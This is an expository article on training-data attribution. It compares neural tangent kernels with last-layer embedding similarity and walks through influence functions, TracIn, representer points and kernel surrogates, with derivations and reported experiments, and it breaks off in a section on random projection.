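# Neural tangent kernels for training-data attribution, compared with embedding similarity

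## What it means to trace a prediction to training examples

Training-data attribution scores each example in a model's training set by its contribution to a chosen output of the model. Engineers use the scores to explain single predictions, look for mislabelled or poisoned data, and decide what to train on next. Many of the faster methods compare each training example with the input whose prediction needs explaining. One approach compares their embeddings, the vectors of activations that a network computes for an input at some layer, usually the last. Another compares their gradients, which measure how the output would change if the network's parameters changed slightly. The neural tangent kernel is the function that compares these gradients.

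Suppose a network trained to tell cats from dogs labels a photograph of a grey cat on a sofa "dog". Tracing that prediction to training examples means finding the images that made the network answer "dog", which may differ from the images that most resemble the photograph. The closest match might be another grey cat on the same sofa with the correct label, and training on that image would presumably have pushed the network away from its mistake. The mistake could instead come from images of grey terriers on sofas, or from a single cat that somebody labelled "dog" by accident. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) warns against judging attribution methods by eye, because visual similarity does not fully capture the influence of one image on another.

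Some notation helps. Write $f(x;\theta)$ for the network's output on input $x$, where $\theta$ is the long list of its parameters. In the example $f$ is a single number, high for "dog" and low for "cat". An attribution method, in the definition of Park and colleagues, takes an example of interest and a training set and returns one real number per training example, its importance to the output. That leaves "importance" open, and the usual way to pin it down is the counterfactual effect: how would the output change if someone retrained the model without certain training examples? For a single example $i$ in a training set $S$ this is

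$$f(x;\theta_S)-f(x;\theta_{S\setminus i}),$$

where $\theta_S$ are the parameters that training on $S$ produces. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives the plain reading of the sign. A positive score means that the model would be less confident in its prediction without the example, and a negative score means that it would be more confident.

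Computing this directly takes one training run per example, so 50,000 images need 50,000 runs. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes the standard alternative, the influence function, an old tool from robust statistics that estimates what happens when one example gets very slightly more weight in training. Most practical methods also score a group by adding up the scores of its examples. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) notes that this over-counts near-duplicates. Ten copies of one picture can each get the full score, although the tenth adds little to the other nine.

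Similarity can be defined with a kernel, a function that scores two inputs by the inner product of their feature vectors, $k(x,x')=\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, which multiplies matching entries and adds them up. If $\phi(x)$ is the final-layer embedding, this is the last-layer kernel, which some papers call the conjugate kernel. It takes little compute and often works well for finding pictures of the same kind of thing. *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) objects that any choice of layer is arbitrary, and that mixing several layers only replaces that choice with an arbitrary choice of weights. It instead defines two inputs as similar to the extent that a parameter change designed to move the network's output on one also moves its output on the other.

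### What one training step does

The output gradient $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that parameter increases. (The loss gradient is the same thing for the loss, the number that training tries to make small.) Now suppose the network takes one more step of gradient descent on training example $i$, with input $x_i$ and target $y_i$, under the squared loss

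$$L_i(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\bigl(y_i-f(x_i;\theta)\bigr)^2 .$$

By the chain rule the loss gradient is $-r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta)$, where $r_i=y_i-f(x_i;\theta)$ is the residual, the target minus the current output. Gradient descent moves against the loss gradient, so a step of size $\eta$ changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,r_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

What does this do to the photograph $x$ that the network got wrong? For a small step the output is close to linear in the parameters, and a first-order Taylor expansion gives

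$$f(x;\theta+\Delta\theta)-f(x;\theta)\;\approx\;\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\Delta\theta\;=\;\eta\,r_i\,K(x,x_i),$$

$$K(x,x_i)=\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta).$$

The inner product $K$ is the tangent kernel. It is a kernel in the sense above, with the output gradient as the feature vector.

In this invented example, the target is $+1$ for dogs and $-1$ for cats, and $\eta=0.001$. The model currently outputs 0.4 for a grey terrier, so the residual is 0.6, and the terrier's kernel value with the test photograph is 50. One step on the terrier raises the test output by 0.03. For the cat on the same sofa, the current output is $-0.5$, the residual is $-0.5$, and the kernel value is 80. The cat is more similar to the test photograph than the terrier is, but one step on it lowers the test output by 0.04 because its residual is negative.

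Charpiat and colleagues derive the same inner product without using a loss function. They consider moving the parameters along $\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta)$ to raise the output on $x$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. This changes the output on $x'$ by $\varepsilon$ times the inner product of the two gradients, divided by the squared length of the gradient at $x$. Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both gradients instead gives a cosine between $-1$ and $1$. They prove that, for a network with one output and an ordinary linear last layer, two inputs with a cosine of exactly 1 get the same output, which is a minimum requirement for a similarity "from the network's perspective".

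Most classifiers have one output per class, so the kernel value for two inputs is a matrix with an entry for each pair of outputs. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the general one-step formula as a product of this matrix with two vectors. One is the training signal, the derivative of the example's loss with respect to the network's outputs. The other is the behaviour signal, the derivative of the quantity to be explained (such as a class score, loss or margin) with respect to the outputs. In the cat-and-dog case, the training signal is the residual with its sign flipped, and the behaviour signal is 1.

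The derivation is accurate enough for small steps, but a small step can affect a model very differently from retraining. Li and colleagues measured the difference with a logistic regression on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. They chose this model because its loss has a single best solution, which they could compute almost exactly. They ranked training examples by the effect of one step, by the effect of five steps, and by the effect of slightly upweighting the example and refitting the model to its new optimum. Kendall's $\tau$, a rank correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.957 between one step and five, but 0.043 between one step and the new optimum. The corresponding values were 0.970 and 0.058 for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. So the one-step score can correctly rank examples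 by the effect of a little more training on each, yet be nearly useless for ranking them by their effect on a refitted model. Part of the reason is that the gradients of all the other training examples counteract the change while the model refits. Influence functions and TRAK, the attribution method of Park and colleagues, account for this with an extra matrix between the two gradients.

### Infinitely wide networks and their fixed kernel

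The name "neural tangent kernel" comes from Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), who were studying training dynamics rather than attribution in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They noticed that during gradient descent the network's outputs change exactly as the one-step formula describes, with the contributions of all training examples added together. For an ordinary network this doesn't simplify much, because the gradients depend on the parameters, so the kernel is random at initialization and changes during training.

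Their main result is that both complications vanish as the number of neurons in each hidden layer goes to infinity (the infinite-width limit). At initialization the kernel converges to a fixed function that depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinearity and the variance of the initial parameters. It then stays constant throughout training. The proofs need a particular scaling of the weights and a few smoothness conditions. *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks* (2025) lists the assumption that matters most here, "lazy training", which means that the parameters barely leave their initial values, so a Taylor expansion around those values stays accurate. This expansion replaces the network by its tangent, which gives the neural tangent kernel its name. Each parameter changes very little, but there are so many that together they still change the output by a useful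 amount.

With a fixed kernel and squared loss, training follows a linear differential equation that one can solve. Averaged over random initializations, the fully trained network predicts

$$f(x)=\sum_i \alpha_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad \alpha=\mathbf{K}^{-1}y,$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ is the matrix of kernel values between all pairs of training examples and $y$ is the vector of their targets. This is kernel regression, an older method that predicts by a weighted sum of similarities, with its regularization (the ridge term) taken to zero. For attribution it is close to a dream result. The prediction splits into one term per training example, and each term is a similarity times a weight. The weights come out of a joint fit, so an example's weight depends on which other examples are present.

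Jacot and colleagues checked how fast real networks approach the limit. They computed the kernel for four-layer networks of width 500 and width 10,000, from ten random initializations each, before training and after 200 steps. The kernel hardly varied between initializations and stayed almost fixed during training in the wider networks, but it varied more and visibly grew in the narrower ones.

### The kernel after training

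In real, finite networks, the kernel drifts during training, and much of the learning happens through that drift. Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) write in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks* that researchers moved away from the infinite-width kernel because infinitely wide models of this kind do not reproduce feature learning, in which a finite network changes what its hidden layers respond to. An explanation of a particular trained network should presumably use the features that network learned. Attribution methods therefore use the empirical neural tangent kernel, or eNTK, which is the inner product of output gradients for the actual finite network, usually computed at its trained parameters.

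Long (2021), in *Properties of the After Kernel*, named that version the after kernel and tested how much training improves it on three two-way classification problems, which were handwritten 3s against 8s, handwritten 5s against 6s, and photographs of cats against dogs. He extracted the kernel from networks of roughly 100,000 parameters before training and at several points during it, and gave each kernel to a support vector machine, a classifier that uses the data only through the kernel. The after kernel gave far fewer test errors than the initial one with fully connected networks on the digits and with a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For convolutional networks on the digits, the initial kernel was already good, which left little room for improvement. Most of the improvement came within a few epochs (passes through the data). For quite a while, the support vector machine outperformed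 the network that had supplied its kernel, until the network caught up. This is consistent with the network settling on its features early and spending the rest of training fitting something close to a linear model on top of them, which is when a kernel taken at one moment is informative.

*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports a similar match. A model fitted with the after kernel, on the same examples that trained the network, came very close to the network's accuracy, while a model fitted with the initial kernel did not. In the same experiments, the after kernel kept improving as the training set grew. If the kernel depends on the training data, removing examples changes the similarities as well as the weights, and an attribution score that holds the kernel fixed misses the change in similarities.

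### A similarity still needs a weight

Once the parameters are fixed, $K(x,x_i)$ does not depend on the label $y_i$. Changing a training picture's label from "cat" to "dog" leaves its kernel value with the test photograph unchanged, although the picture would now push the output in the opposite direction. The inner product of two embeddings doesn't depend on the label either. Li and colleagues show that similarity alone does measure a counterfactual effect, though one that interests few people, which is how much the output on $x$ would rise after one step that increases the output on $x_i$, whatever its label.

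Their test with wrong labels shows how much omitting the training signal matters in practice. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images after corrupting 20% of the labels, then ranked the training images by how much harm each method attributed to them. Measured by area under the precision-recall curve, a random order scored 0.198, embedding similarity 0.216, and tangent-kernel similarity 0.197. The inner product of gradients that include the training signal scored between 0.345 and 0.402, depending on the behaviour it was set to explain. The "tangent kernel" here covered only the last layer, so the result doesn't show how the full kernel would perform, though a full kernel without labels would have the same problem. In a follow-up run, multiplying embedding similarity by a training signal raised its score from 0.218 to 0.337. In a second follow-up, on a language model fine-tuned on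 examples that included some wrong answers, the training signal alone did not help, but adding both signals raised embedding similarity from 0.100 to 0.984. Much of the gap that papers report between "similarity" and "gradient" methods may therefore come from these signals, and less of it from the choice of feature vector.

There are two common sources for the weight. One is the residual, or its equivalent for another loss, as in the one-step formula. It has a drawback at the end of training: the residual of a well-fitted example is close to zero, so an example that did a great deal of work early on can end up with almost no score. With noisy labels it gets worse, since Charpiat and colleagues note that what remains of the loss gradient at convergence points in random directions. The other source is a fitted coefficient. Engel and colleagues fit a linear model on top of the kernel values,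 using the network's own training set, and define the attribution of example $i$ to class $c$ as

$$A(x,x_i)^c=W_{c,i}\,K(x,x_i)+\frac{b_c}{N},$$

where $W_{c,i}$ is the fitted weight, $b_c$ a constant for the class and $N$ the number of training examples. The attributions add up to the fitted model's score for the class, and computing them requires no label for the test input. They explain the network only insofar as the fitted model behaves like it.

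Each of these scores rests on some approximation, and whether the approximation holds for a given network has to be tested. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent findings that influence estimates for large language models correspond only weakly to the effects of actually removing or reweighting the data. Researchers have tested the scores in several ways. Some fit a kernel model to imitate the network and measure how closely the two agree. Others look at what the top-ranked training examples have in common with the test input, or use planted backdoors and known class labels, where the right answer is clear in advance. The most direct check is to remove training examples, retrain, and see whether the scores predicted the new outputs, which the linear datamodeling score quantifies. For language models, researchers can check whether the scores find the training sentences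 that state a fact the model has learned. They can also train on the highest-scoring data and see whether the resulting model is better.

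## What the tangent kernel contains that last-layer similarity leaves out

In a network that ends in a linear layer, last-layer similarity is one term of the tangent kernel. The kernel is the inner product of two output gradients, which splits into a sum with one term per layer, and the final layer's term is the inner product of the two embeddings. Last-layer similarity omits the terms for the earlier layers. Whether those terms help with attribution has to be tested experimentally.

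### One term per layer

A fully connected layer multiplies its input vector $h$ by a matrix of weights $W$ to produce $z=Wh$. The weight $W_{jk}$ affects the network's output only through $z_j$, where it multiplies $h_k$. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to that weight is $\delta_j h_k$, where $\delta_j=\partial f/\partial z_j$. The vector $\delta$ is the backpropagated signal. It measures how strongly the output depends on each of the layer's units, and the standard algorithm for gradients computes it by working backwards from the output. For two examples, the inner product of the layer's gradients is

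$$\sum_{j,k}\delta_j h_k\,\delta'_j h'_k=(h\cdot h')\,(\delta\cdot\delta').$$

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020) derived this factorization to save computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, taking the dot product of the two gradients directly requires a million multiplications, one per weight, but computing the two factors requires only about 2,000. The first factor is large when the layer receives similar inputs for both examples, and the second is large when the output depends on the layer's units in a similar way for both. If either factor is zero, changing the layer's weights to fit one example does not change the output on the other, to first order.

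The full gradient is just the gradients of all the layers placed end to end, so the tangent kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}(h_{\ell-1}\cdot h'_{\ell-1})\,(\delta_\ell\cdot\delta'_\ell),$$

where $h_0$ is the raw input and $h_{L-1}$ the final-layer embedding. Trainable biases add an extra $\delta_\ell\cdot\delta'_\ell$ per layer. Convolutional and attention layers apply the same weights at many positions, and there the sum also runs over all pairs of positions, one from each input.

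With a single output, $\delta_L=1$ and the last term is the last-layer kernel. Engel and colleagues point out that the last-layer kernel is also an additive part of the trace NTK, which sums the tangent kernel over matching outputs. They suggest that the other terms might matter for attribution because networks usually narrow towards the final embedding, which removes information that the classification may not need but that could still help tell training examples apart. The all-layer embedding kernel recovers some of this information by adding up inner products of activations from many layers. But it has no counterpart to $\delta\cdot\delta'$, so two inputs can score highly for sharing features that hardly affect the output.

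### A network with two hidden units

A very small network is enough to make the two kernels disagree. Let

$$f(x)=a_1\,\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+a_2\,\mathrm{relu}(x_2),\qquad a=(1,-1),$$

where $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Both layers of weights are trainable, and the first-layer weights currently equal the identity matrix, which is why they don't appear in the formula. The test point is $(2,1)$. Its embedding is also $(2,1)$, and its signal at the first layer is $(1,-1)$.

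| | A = (2, −1) | B = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (2, 0) | (1, 2) |
| First-layer signal | (1, 0) | (1, −1) |
| Last-layer inner product with test point | 4 | 4 |
| Raw-input product × signal product | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 |
| Tangent kernel | 7 | 12 |
| Last-layer cosine | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Tangent-kernel cosine | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The last-layer inner products are equal for A and B, but the tangent kernel is larger for B. With cosines, A ranks first by the last layer and B ranks first by the tangent kernel. The difference comes from the second hidden unit, which is off for A, so a training step on A can't change any weight into or out of that unit. A step on B changes the weights of both units that the test point uses.

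Moving all the parameters by 0.01 times B's gradient raises the test output from 1 to 1.1196, close to the 1.12 that the kernel predicts. The same step with A's gradient raises it to 1.0706. If only the last layer is updated, both steps raise it to exactly 1.04. Last-layer similarity therefore gives the right answer when all the other layers are frozen.

B and the test point share the weights that produce their outputs, but the network outputs 1 on the test point and $-1$ on B. B's top rank therefore doesn't mean that the network treats them as the same kind of thing.

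The first-layer term also contains the raw input product, so a larger tangent kernel doesn't necessarily mean that two examples are more conceptually similar. If we replace A with $(2,-5)$, the embedding, output and signal stay the same, but the raw input product falls from 3 to $-1$ and the tangent kernel from 7 to 3. This reflects a real effect of training, since a step on the new point moves the weight from the second input to the first hidden unit five times as far as a step on A, but it is hardly a conceptual difference. For photographs, the raw product compares pixels, so two pictures with the same bright background could have a large first-layer term with little else in common. The signal product may shrink that term or reverse its sign, but the formula doesn't guarantee either.

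### What the label contributes

Many attribution methods compare gradients of the loss instead of gradients of the model's output. Engel and colleagues object that computing the loss gradient for a test input requires a label, which new data often lack.

In the usual setup for classification, a softmax turns the network's class scores into a vector of probabilities $p$, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. The derivative of this loss with respect to the class scores is $p-y$, where $y$ has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. This is the backpropagated signal at the last layer, so the inner product of two last-layer loss gradients is

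$$\bigl[(p-y)\cdot(p'-y')\bigr]\times(h\cdot h').$$

Suppose two photographs have identical embeddings, and the model gives each a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog". If both are labeled "cat", then $p-y=(-0.4,\,0.4)$ for both and the first factor is 0.32. If one is labeled "dog" instead, its $p-y$ is $(0.6,\,-0.6)$ and the factor is $-0.48$. A training step on one photograph lowers the loss on the other when the product is positive and raises it when the product is negative, so the effect here depends on the labels even though the embedding similarity is the same in both cases.

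With two classes, $p-y$ points along $(-1,1)$ or $(1,-1)$. The cosine of two last-layer loss gradients is therefore the cosine of the embeddings, with a minus sign if the labels differ. Any further difference between the two methods must come from gradient lengths or the earlier layers.

A gradient's length depends mostly on how well the model already fits the example. The residual with its sign flipped, $p-y$, multiplies the gradient of every layer, and it is close to zero when the fit is good. If the model gave both cats a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.6, the label factor would fall from 0.32 to 0.0002. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) shows that the factor for two examples of different classes shrinks quadratically as the model becomes more confident. It concludes that their gradients also become closer to perpendicular, but the shrinking alone doesn't imply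 this. With two classes, $p-y$ and $p'-y'$ for different labels point in exactly opposite directions at any confidence level, and with ten classes and evenly spread errors their cosine stays at $-1/9$.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, gets around the vanishing gradients by summing loss-gradient products over checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(x_i,x)=\sum_t \eta_t\,\nabla_\theta L_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla_\theta L_x(\theta_t).$$

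Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $L_x$ is the loss on the test input. The paper compared scores from single checkpoints with scores that traced every training step, using a network trained on handwritten digits. A checkpoint from the middle of training correlated better with the full trace than the last checkpoint did. The paper recommends choosing checkpoints from periods when the loss is falling steadily, and warns that the final model alone may give noisy scores.

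Badly fitted examples have such large loss gradients that they appear to strongly influence many different test inputs. In one demonstration, Pruthi and colleagues looked for training articles that counted against classifying Manuel Azaña, a Spanish prime minister, as an office-holder. They saw a clear pattern only after filtering out the misclassified articles. The remaining ones described artists with some connection to politics.

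### Writing a prediction as a sum over training examples

Last-layer similarity has one theoretical advantage. Under a condition on how the last layer was trained, it exactly decomposes the network's prediction, with a weight for each training example. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) derived this result in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* by adapting the representer theorem, a classical result about kernel methods.

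Write the class scores as $s(x)=V h(x)$, with last-layer weights $V$. Suppose that training minimizes the average loss over $n$ examples plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert V\rVert^2$ on the size of those weights, and that it has reached a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s(x_i)}\,h_i^{\top}+2\lambda V=0,$$

and solving for $V$ gives

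$$V=\sum_i\alpha_i h_i^{\top},\qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial s(x_i)},\qquad s(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,(h_i\cdot h(x)).$$

Each training example's contribution is its embedding similarity to the test input multiplied by a weight $\alpha_i$, which has one entry per class. For cross-entropy, $\alpha_i$ is proportional to $y_i-p_i$. So when the two embeddings have a positive inner product, the training example raises the test input's score for the example's own class and lowers its scores for the others.

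The penalty is essential because without it, the stationarity condition requires only that the residuals balance out and doesn't constrain $V$. The penalty also prevents the residuals from all being zero, since $V$ would then be zero too. They may be tiny, but dividing by $\lambda$ scales them up to a useful size. In a comparison on CIFAR-10, Yeh and colleagues found that influence functions gave every training example a score of exactly zero for over 30% of the test images. Influence functions estimate the change in the test loss, and that loss is flat wherever the model is very confident. Representer values explain the class score instead, and they were not close to zero.

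Most networks do not meet the conditions as trained. For a model trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues fit a new, penalized last layer to reproduce the old model's outputs, then decompose that layer. This took less than a minute for an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the reconstructed probabilities had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. Most of those probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to get.

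The signs of the weights can also help explain a classifier's mistakes. A classifier of animal photographs got 15 of 181 test pictures of antelopes wrong, labeling 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the training images that most lowered the "antelope" score included the same four pictures. Each showed antelopes with another animal, such as an elephant or a zebra, and was labeled as the other animal. Embedding similarity would also have found these pictures, but the weights are needed to tell that they counted against the right answer.

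Pruthi and colleagues object that the refitted model is a different model, so the explanation may not be faithful to the original. They also find it unclear how to extend the method to influence that flows through the lower layers. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, also lists the restriction to the final layer as a drawback compared with influence functions, which in principle use the whole model. This restriction seems the more serious problem, because the decomposition, though exact, treats the embeddings as fixed, and the training examples shaped those too. An example that taught the network to recognize hooves gets no credit for it unless its embedding aligns with the test input's.

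### Any kernel, with one weight per example

The form of the decomposition, a weight times a similarity, does not depend on the choice of kernel. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers* (2023), argue that attribution scores should have this form and derive it from axioms. Under one axiom, a training example whose score on itself is zero should have a score of zero on every other input. Under another, if two examples each have a nonzero score on themselves, but the first has a score of zero on the second, then the second should have a score of zero on the first.

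The axiom that does most of the work concerns cycles. For any loop of training examples, the product of the scores should be the same in both directions:

$$\phi(x_1\!\to\!x_2)\,\phi(x_2\!\to\!x_3)\,\phi(x_3\!\to\!x_1)=\phi(x_3\!\to\!x_2)\,\phi(x_2\!\to\!x_1)\,\phi(x_1\!\to\!x_3).$$

Scores of the form $\alpha_i K(x_i,x)$ satisfy it, since each weight appears once on either side and $K$ is symmetric. The theorem goes the other way too. Together with continuity and a technical condition on determinants, the axioms leave only scores of the form

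$$\phi(x_i\to x)=\alpha_i\,K(x_i,x).$$

Tsai and colleagues call $\alpha_i$ the global importance of the example, because it is the same for every test input, and $K$ the local importance. Under a further axiom, efficiency, the scores must add up to the prediction. They do so exactly only if some weighted sum of kernel values reproduces the network; otherwise one has to use the closest fit.

The axioms do not determine which kernel to use. They allow the last-layer kernel, the tangent kernel and the influence-function kernel, which puts the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives between the two gradients. It is also unclear why the true counterfactual effects in a deep network should satisfy the cycle axiom. The theorem is best read as describing what many existing methods have in common. Even TracIn fits only loosely, because it uses a different tangent kernel at each checkpoint.

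The shared form allows a controlled comparison in which the weights stay fixed and only the kernel changes. Tsai and colleagues ran this comparison with small convolutional networks on two-class versions of two image datasets and two text datasets. For each test input, they removed the training examples with the most negative scores, up to a tenth of the training set, retrained, and measured how much the prediction score rose. A larger rise is better, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

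| Dataset | Last-layer kernel | Tangent kernel before training | Tangent kernel after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 3.18 ± 0.46 | 3.52 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 2.26 ± 0.13 | 1.35 ± 0.20 | 3.26 ± 0.19 |
| Toxicity (online comments) | 1.34 ± 0.22 | 0.63 ± 0.22 | 2.08 ± 0.23 |
| AG News (news articles) | 2.14 ± 0.27 | 1.81 ± 0.27 | 2.56 ± 0.27 |

After training, the tangent kernel does clearly better than the last layer on photographs and comments, and the two perform equally well on digits. Before training, the tangent kernel has the lowest average on all four datasets, even though it includes a term for every layer. The terms for the earlier layers seem to help only once the network has learned useful features.

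The choice of weights mattered at least as much as the choice of kernel. In the table, each example's weight is the sum of its residuals over training. With the trained tangent kernel on CIFAR-10, using the weights of a fitted kernel model instead lowered the result from 3.26 to 2.27, about as much as switching to the last-layer kernel did. On MNIST, the same change of weights lowered it from 3.52 to 1.88, far more than any change of kernel in the table.

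### The case against last-layer gradients

Many implementations of influence functions and TracIn use only the last layer's gradients because the full gradients are too large. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh et al., 2022) argues that the last layer is close to the worst choice for text classifiers, because most examples pass through "shared logic" by that point and so their gradients look alike. In a small convolutional network trained on AG News, the average cosine similarity between the loss gradients of two examples was 0.035 in the first layer and 0.23 in the last.

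When most training examples have gradients on the same weights, those gradients largely cancel. Yeh and colleagues measure this cancellation for a set of weights by adding up the lengths of all the examples' gradients, multiplied by the step size, and dividing by how far the weights moved. A high ratio means many examples get large scores through weights that barely changed. The ratio was 1,863 for the first layer and 2,966 for the last. It was 16,789 for the biases, compared with 2,555 for the other weights, although the biases made up only 102 of about 21,000 parameters outside the word embeddings. Leaving the biases out of the scores improved the results of both kinds of deletion test, and the later experiments omit them.

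The deletion tests follow the same pattern. For each test text, Yeh and colleagues removed the training examples with either the highest or the lowest attribution scores, retrained, and recorded the average change in the score of the correct class. Removing the lowest-scoring examples should raise the correct class's score. It rose by 0.045 with first-layer gradients and by 0.046 with gradients from all layers, but fell by 0.032 with last-layer gradients. Including the last layer in the sum, as the tangent kernel does, did little harm.

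Their own method, TracIn-WE, uses only the gradients of the word embeddings, the trainable vectors that represent each word at the network's input. The input factor in the factorization is therefore crude, 1 for the same word and 0 for different words. But the method does more than count shared words, because the backpropagated signal for each word has passed through all the higher layers and depends on the context. For the word "not", the product of the signals was 0.34 between a sentence pair containing "I do not like him" and one containing "I do not like to read", but $-0.05$ between the first pair and one containing "not only".

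For a BERT transformer language model fine-tuned to detect toxic comments, removing the lowest-scoring training examples raised the model's output for the correct class by 0.149 when the scores came from TracIn-WE and by 0.023 when they came from last-layer gradients. As a control, Yeh and colleagues kept the loss factor of the last-layer score but replaced the embedding similarity with word overlap. This gave 0.063, so the final embeddings did worse than word overlap on this task. On the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, word overlap gave only 0.005 and last-layer gradients 0.026, while a shortened version of TracIn-WE reached 0.169. Yeh and colleagues limit their criticism of last-layer similarity to networks trained as a whole to produce a single classification score. It may not apply to text generation, or to models with only the last layer fine-tuned.

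Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, dispute much of the explanation. They fine-tuned four language models, with up to 7 billion parameters, on standard language-understanding tasks with some deliberately wrong labels. They scored the training examples with each group of layers separately, removed the worst 30% and retrained. The amount of cancellation in a group of layers barely predicted the accuracy of the retrained model, with rank correlations between $-0.3$ and 0.3. The early and middle attention layers usually did best, and the word embeddings were best only in some cases. For Llama 3.2 1B, no method beat removing examples at random, so the ranking of its layers probably means little.

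The two papers partly agree about the last layer. In Vitel and Chhabra's experiments, the classification head (the final layer) was generally the weakest when they averaged its scores over the validation examples, which stand in for test inputs. But when they instead gave each validation example a limited number of votes for the training examples it ranked lowest, TracIn on the classification head rose from 12th place to joint first for the 7-billion-parameter model. Some of the layer's apparent weakness therefore came from averaging, which lets a few very large scores decide the result. The tangent kernel has a related problem because it adds up the layers' contributions without rescaling them, so layers with larger gradients can dominate. That weighting is right for one small step of gradient descent, but not necessarily for finding mislabelled examples.

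## Fitting kernel models to imitate a network

Each prediction of a fitted kernel model is an exact sum of contributions from the training examples. Whether these contributions also explain the network's predictions depends on how closely the model imitates the network. To measure this, Engel and colleagues fitted a surrogate model for each of six kernels and compared its confidence with the network's on test inputs. The trace NTK surrogate imitated both networks in the comparison most closely, and the last-layer kernel did noticeably worse. But this ranking depends on how they scaled the kernels and on what they fitted the surrogates to.

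The surrogate's class scores for an input $x$ are

$$s(x)=W\,\kappa(x)+b,$$

where $\kappa(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and all $N$ training examples, and $W$ has a row for each class and a column for each training example. Engel and colleagues learned $W$ and $b$ with the cross-entropy loss on the network's own training set, using the true labels. As before, an example's attribution is its fitted weight times its kernel value, plus an equal share of $b$. If a training picture of a dog has a weight of 0.005 for "dog" and a kernel value of 0.6 with the test photograph, it adds 0.003 to the photograph's "dog" score.

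Earlier researchers mostly tested whether a kernel model is as accurate as the network. This is a weak test, because two classifiers that are each right 93% of the time can disagree on up to 14% of inputs. It is also easy to pass. *Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (Schwab, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trained network's tangent kernel often performs as well as the network or better. On the two networks in the main comparison, all six surrogates came within 0.6 percentage points of the network's accuracy, so accuracy would hardly have distinguished them.

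### The kernels

Write $g_c(x)$ for the gradient of the class-$c$ output with respect to the parameters. For two inputs, the full tangent kernel is a $C\times C$ matrix of the inner products $g_c(x)\cdot g_{c'}(x')$, where $C$ is the number of classes. The trace NTK keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, adds it up and scales the result:

$$\mathrm{trNTK}(x,x')=\frac{\sum_c g_c(x)\cdot g_c(x')}{\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g_c(x)\rVert^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_c\lVert g_c(x')\rVert^2}}.$$

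In other words, it joins an input's $C$ gradients into one long vector and takes the cosine of two such vectors. Engel and colleagues also tested the numerator alone to see how the scaling affects the results.

The pseudo-NTK is cheaper. It adds up the class scores before differentiating, so each input needs one gradient instead of $C$:

$$\mathrm{pNTK}(x,x')=\frac1C\Bigl(\sum_c g_c(x)\Bigr)\cdot\Bigl(\sum_c g_c(x')\Bigr).$$

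Multiplying this out gives the diagonal terms of the full kernel plus all the products between different classes. Mohamadi and Sutherland, who proposed this approximation, proved that its error shrinks as one over the square root of the width for wide fully connected networks at initialization.

After training, the approximation is harder to justify. The cross-entropy signal $p-y$ sums to zero over the classes, so an ordinary gradient step never changes the sum of the last layer's weight vectors. The sum of the class scores depends on the embedding only through this weight sum, so the signal that reaches the earlier layers in the pseudo-NTK contains nothing that the last layer has learned about telling classes apart. If weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights) brings the weight sum to zero, only the last layer's term is left in the kernel. This may explain the similarity that Engel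 and colleagues were surprised to find between the pseudo-NTK and the last-layer kernel.

They also used the last-layer kernel as a cosine and normalized the all-layer embedding kernel. The all-layer kernel also depends on what counts as a layer. For ResNet18, an image classifier, their list runs from the first convolution to the class scores. It includes both each group of layers and the last block in that group, which have the same output, so some activations count twice. Charpiat and colleagues' objection applies here: mixing layers only replaces an arbitrary choice of layer with arbitrary weights.

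### Random projection and what it saves

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10 classes, so its full tangent kernel is a 500,000 by 500,000 matrix. Its 250 billion entries take 1 TB at four bytes each. The trace NTK has only one entry per pair of images, so it takes 10 GB.

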